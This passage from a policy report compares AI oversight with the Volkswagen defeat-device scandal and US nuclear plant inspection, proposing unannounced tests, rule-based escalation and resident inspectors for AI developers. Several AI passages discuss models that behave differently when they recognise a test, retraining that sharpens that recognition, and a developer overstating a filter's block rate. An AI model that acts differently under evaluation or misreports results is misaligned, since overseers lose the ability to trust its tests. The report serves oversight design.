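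Volkswagen denied this at first. On 19 November Audi admitted that the engines had three undisclosed control devices and that one was a defeat device, and it admitted more in 2016. The testers had found in under six weeks what questioning the company had not revealed. They knew by then what they were looking for, so the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the new tests. In all, about 585,000 cars sold in the United States contained such software.

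### Unannounced tests and tests on the road

On 25 September, the EPA also told manufacturers in writing that it might test any car, or require the manufacturer to test it, using driving patterns and conditions that a car could reasonably encounter in normal use (The Auto Channel, *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement*, 2015). The agency did not disclose the new patterns, so manufacturers knew that there would be extra tests but could not program a car to recognise them.

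The EPA continued to use the published test to decide whether a car met the limit, and used an unannounced one to find out whether the car behaved differently elsewhere. A secret test can seem unfair because a company should know in advance what standard it has to meet, but this approach largely avoided that problem. An honest manufacturer had no need to know the unannounced test's driving pattern, though it might still have to explain an innocent anomaly, because emissions vary with hills, weather and speed.

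Europe had weaker checks. The ICCT's 2015 comparison found that European regulators did no confirmatory testing before sale, and that only some member states tested cars in use, without legal consequences. The British government learned of the software on 18 September 2015 and set up a *Vehicle emissions testing programme* to see whether other companies were doing the same. It found no similar cheating outside the Volkswagen group, but emissions from the newest generation of diesel cars still averaged about six times the laboratory limit on the road. A large gap between test and use is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove intent to deceive.

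From September 2017 the European Union required new car models to pass a test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory. The road test initially allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx, and the EU later reduced that allowance. The road test is harder for a car's software to recognise because traffic makes every trip different. But the rules specify permitted temperatures, altitudes and shares of town, country and motorway driving, so a manufacturer could design a car that meets the NOx limit only within those bounds.

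A second reform, Regulation 2018/858, has applied since September 2020. National authorities approve new models, and before the reform the European Commission depended on them to find violations. The Commission can now test cars on the market itself, order recalls throughout the Union and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. It can therefore act even when a national authority is reluctant to challenge an important local employer. National authorities must also make at least one check for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in their country the previous year.

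### How far the comparison with AI holds

CARB's method of changing one feature of the test also suits AI models that can recognise when they are being tested fairly well. To test the 99% claim, officials could send the filter 300 requests in the developer's format and 300 with the same content placed in ordinary customers' conversations. If three of the first set and 30 of the second got through, the probability of a difference that large arising by chance would be less than one in 100,000.

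The second set might, however, be harder to block. To rule that out, officials would need a comparison like the BMW, perhaps another developer's filter that handled both sets equally well. Undercover tests, which the EU's AI Office can already run on some chatbots, are the closest equivalent to the university's road study, but officials cannot run them on a model that only the developer's staff can use.

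The most important difference from an AI model is that people deliberately designed Volkswagen's software to recognise the test. Managers approved it, engineers discussed it in emails, and the employee who spoke up on 19 August knew what it did. A model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. There might then be no incriminating emails and nobody able to confess, so questioning staff would achieve less. A threat to withhold approval could still make a developer investigate its model, but even an honest developer might give one wrong explanation after another.

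Repairs are riskier for the same reason. Volkswagen's engineers had to add the steering-wheel check deliberately, but a developer that retrained a model to correct bad behaviour found in tests might accidentally teach it to recognise tests better. An oversight body should therefore check a repaired model with tests that the developer did not use in the retraining.

NOx also has an agreed unit and a legal limit, so two laboratories can measure the same car and compare their figures. Testers of an AI model's filter have no such shared standard yet. The Volkswagens' excess emissions were large and continuous, so a few drives were enough to reveal them, whereas thousands of unannounced tests could miss a rare failure in a model.

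Finally, regulators could refuse Volkswagen a certificate without first proving fraud. Neither the EU AI Act nor the state laws in Illinois, California and New York require a developer to obtain official safety approval before releasing a general-purpose model. The European Commission has to justify keeping a model off the market, so a developer with a doubtful safety claim can keep selling the model while officials look for that justification. A law that required approval for the most capable models would give an oversight body the leverage that CARB had over Volkswagen in August 2015. It would also delay safe models whenever the body lacked the staff to test them promptly.

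## Nuclear plant inspection in the United States: escalation by written rule

CARB's officials had to decide for themselves when to stop questioning Volkswagen and change the test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, makes most such decisions in advance. Since April 2000 its Reactor Oversight Process has used a published table, the action matrix, to set the amount of extra inspection according to the evidence about a plant. The current rules for the matrix are in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026). The EU AI Act, by contrast, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model under specified conditions but never requires it to do so.

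### Indicators, findings and colours

The matrix uses performance indicators and inspection findings. The indicators are figures that the company running a plant sends to the NRC every three months, such as the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. *Reactor Performance* (2024), by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, puts the number of indicators at nearly two dozen. NRC inspectors make a finding when they conclude that the company has failed to meet a standard it should have met.

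Each indicator and finding gets one of four colours. Green means very low safety significance, White low, Yellow moderate and Red high. For most faults in reactor equipment, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the yearly probability of core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt.

| Colour | Increase in the yearly probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
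| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Analysts estimate the increase with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the ways an accident could start, combined with the failure rates of the pumps, valves and people that should stop it. Suppose a broken backup pump raises the risk of core damage by 2 in 10,000 a year, and nobody notices for a tenth of a year. The increase for that year is 2 in 100,000, so the finding is Yellow. If staff had noticed within two weeks, the finding would have been White.

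Nobody can calculate how much a badly trained guard adds to the risk of core damage, so the NRC grades security and emergency planning by written criteria instead.

### What each column brings

Every plant receives baseline inspections. The colours determine the plant's column in the matrix, and the column determines what the NRC does beyond the baseline.

| Column | What puts a plant there | Extra inspection | Estimated time |
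|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the company identified itself | None | None |
| 2 | Any other White results | Procedure 95001 | 16–40 hours for one White issue, 80–120 for two |
| 3 | One Yellow result | Procedure 95002 | About 200 hours |
| 4 | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | Procedure 95003 | A large team for several weeks |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Shutdown order and special oversight | Until the NRC allows a restart |

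In Column 2 the company must first investigate itself by finding the root cause of the problem, checking whether the same fault exists elsewhere and planning a repair. Under the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026), inspectors don't have to repeat this analysis, but they must challenge it, not just confirm that it exists.

In Column 3, inspectors also have to investigate for themselves. The NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 3 (Degraded Performance) Inputs* (2021) gives the example of a valve whose motor was too weak. Inspectors should test the company's analysis by sampling other valves. If the weak motor resulted from a faulty design guide, they should read other design guides too.

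Procedure 95003 covers the full range of a plant's problems, including whether employees feel free to raise concerns. For the inspection of the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, a team of about 20 spent some three weeks on site in late 2016 and early 2017. If each member worked 40 hours a week, the total was about 2,400 hours, or 12 times the estimate for a 95002 inspection. The procedure also requires the NRC team to determine whether the oversight process responded properly to the plant's decline before the plant reached Column 4. An AI law could usefully include a similar requirement, because a serious failure at a developer may also be a failure of the body that supervised it.

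A plant can't leave a column just because its figures improve. If a White indicator returns to Green before the extra inspection is complete, the NRC opens a substitute White finding. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could not end an investigation by replacing the filter.

Officials can depart from the matrix, but a regional office must explain why in a memorandum, which the agency's executive director must approve and the NRC normally publishes. Applying the matrix also takes some judgement, because the NRC puts a plant in Column 5 when it loses confidence that the company can operate safely.

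### Palo Verde, 2004 to 2009

In 2004, engineers at Palo Verde, a three-reactor plant in Arizona, realised that the company had left sections of emergency cooling pipe empty for years. After a leak, air from those pipes could have damaged the pumps meant to cool the fuel. The NRC rated the finding Yellow in April 2005, which put all three reactors in Column 3. Inspectors who came to check the repairs kept the finding open because the company had not adequately dealt with the causes.

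An emergency diesel generator at Unit 3 failed twice in 2006, and the NRC added a White finding in early 2007. Under the rules at the time, a new White on top of a long-standing Yellow moved Unit 3 to Column 4. The NRC did a 95003 inspection in late 2007, and the company committed in writing to a programme of improvements. Inspectors checked the improvements one by one, and in March 2009 the NRC returned all three reactors to Column 1.

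The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a frequent critic of the NRC, called Palo Verde a success story. But the plant's reactors had spent more than four years in the poorer columns of the matrix, and the group complained that nearly a fifth of American reactors had spent at least 40% of the decade in those columns. The matrix made the NRC escalate and kept it from stopping early, but it could not make the company improve quickly.

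### When something happens suddenly

The matrix relies on quarterly figures and completed findings, so it is too slow for accidents and other sudden events. For these, the NRC uses Management Directive 8.3. Analysts quickly estimate the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have led to core damage given what had actually failed.

When the estimated probability that an event will lead to core damage is about 1 in 1,000,000, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) managers can order a special inspection, usually by a few inspectors from the regional office. At about 1 in 100,000, they can send an augmented inspection team, which includes specialists from elsewhere in the agency. At about 1 in 10,000, the NRC can consider an incident investigation team, which reports to the executive director and excludes people who had a significant role in overseeing the plant. The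 ranges overlap, so managers also consider factors such as whether the failure was unexpected or could affect other plants.

The NRC also sent an augmented inspection team to Palo Verde after a fault on a power line cut all three reactors off from the grid in June 2004. This problem was separate from the empty pipes, and neither investigation had to wait for the other.

### Inspectors with a desk at the plant

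The NRC stations resident inspectors at every operating plant, traditionally at least two. They have offices on site, read the plant's records of faults, attend its meetings and walk around the equipment. They have normally had to leave a plant within seven years, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

NRC inspectors get their access from the Atomic Energy Act and a regulation, 10 CFR 50.70. The company must provide free office space and give inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of its regular employees. Its staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. A company accepts these duties when it takes a licence, so the NRC does not need suspicion or a new legal order for each visit. The owner of Barlow's could turn an inspector away until the inspector had a warrant, but a nuclear operator that did so would risk its licence.

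### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and corroded through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick held back the high-pressure water.

The plant was in Column 1. No indicator measured corrosion. One tracked leaking coolant, but the leak was too small to cross its threshold. Rust-coloured deposits had flowed from the lid during refuelling in 2000, and rust had repeatedly clogged the filters of a radiation monitor. NRC inspectors knew of some of these signs but did not recognise what they meant together.

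The NRC had also relied on the company's word about the lid. In August 2001 it asked the operators of similar reactors about cracked nozzles and wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect them by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator, part of FirstEnergy, said its earlier inspections had been adequate. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down but agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002. In 2006 the operator accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and agreed to pay $28 million.

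An NRC task force concluded in 2002 that the agency had failed to put together information it already had, and that both the agency and the industry had failed to follow up on similar problems at other plants. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the NRC's inspections and assessments had given it an inaccurate and incomplete picture of the plant. Permanent access to the plant had not prevented this, because people rarely entered the area around the lid while the reactor was running, and inspectors had to know that the lid needed a closer look.

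The NRC rated the corrosion Red in 2003 and kept the plant shut until March 2004. It also ordered regular inspections of reactor lids across the industry. According to the revision history of the NRC rulebook, a 2004 change on the use of independent assessments came from the task force, and in 2006 the agency gave more weight to safety culture. But stronger supplemental inspections help only after a plant has left Column 1, and Davis-Besse was still there before the corrosion was found. The compulsory lid inspections were the more direct remedy because they did not depend on anyone suspecting a problem.

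### Fewer inspections and higher thresholds

Of the 95 reactors in the process, 90 were in the top category for 2025 and five in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The NRC cites better performance since 2000 as one reason to inspect less. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 and Executive Order 14300 of 2025 also pushed the agency to become more efficient.

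On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved revisions to the Reactor Oversight Process that Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) calls the most substantial since the process began. The law firm reports a cut of about 38% in resources for safety inspections and 50% for security inspections. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* also gives a figure of 38%, but for the combined effect of these changes, earlier ones from 2025 and the plans for security.

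One of the reduced inspections examines how well a company finds and fixes its own problems, which was the central weakness at Davis-Besse. According to *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, by the NRC engineers Obadina and Siwy, two people will now carry it out every three years instead of four, and they will cover one area instead of four. This averages 35 hours a year. The commissioners had an option to cut further, by keeping this inspection only as a response to problems.

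Companies will also take over force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attack tests a plant's guards. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will stop leading these exercises by 2028 and watch while the companies lead them. This is similar to officials going from writing their own requests to test an AI developer's filter to watching the developer use its own requests.

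The NRC raised the thresholds for escalation in May. Under the 2024 edition of its *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, three White results in the same area of performance moved a plant to Column 3. Now any number of them leaves it in Column 2, although procedure 95001 gives time estimates for only one or two. The NRC also removed the rule that sent Palo Verde's Unit 3 to Column 4. With one Yellow and one White, the reactor would now stay in Column 3 and receive a 95002 inspection.

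A White finding that the company itself identified no longer moves a plant out of Column 1. This rewards companies for looking for faults, and inspectors still review the company's analysis. It also makes a plant's column a less reliable guide to how many faults the plant has.

In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners told staff to assess the combined effect of the changes and allowed them to adjust inspections again if safety performance declines significantly. But inspectors produce much of the evidence of a decline. With fewer inspection hours, they may report fewer findings, and a plant's ratings could improve while its safety gets worse. Fixed rules limit what officials can do in a particular case, but the agency can still change the rules for all cases.

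### What AI oversight could copy

An AI regulator would first need indicators that all developers calculate in the same way. So far it has only some of the data for them. Officials could count, by quarter, the serious incidents that developers must report under the EU and state laws. But the laws define incidents differently, and a developer that monitors its agents carefully may report more incidents than one that doesn't. Block rates aren't comparable yet either.

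AI risk has no accepted measure equivalent to core damage probability. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because the industry has run many similar pumps for decades, and because these failures, unlike attacks, don't come from someone searching for a plant's weaknesses.

But rule-based escalation doesn't require such a measure, because the NRC escalates by rule without one in security and emergency planning. A law could require the regulator to demand the files when a developer overstates a block rate by one percentage point, and to order a directed test when it overstates the rate by two. The developer that published 99.2% when the full figure was 96.8% overstated it by 2.4 points, so officials would have to order a test. Another rule could require a commissioned investigation whenever a developer leaves out results without saying so. The cut-offs would be somewhat arbitrary,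 but the regulator would choose them before knowing which company they would affect.

AI auditors have permanent access to developers only by agreement. METR's team at Anthropic has something close to a resident inspector's daily access, but no licence obliges Anthropic to provide it. Staffing need not be the main obstacle to a public programme of resident inspectors. Two residents at each of the ten or so leading developers would total about 20 people, roughly half the number who work on AI safety at the EU's AI Office. They would need the authority and skill to run their own tests on the models. The inspectors at Davis-Besse had offices at the plant but still depended on the company's account of the reactor lid.
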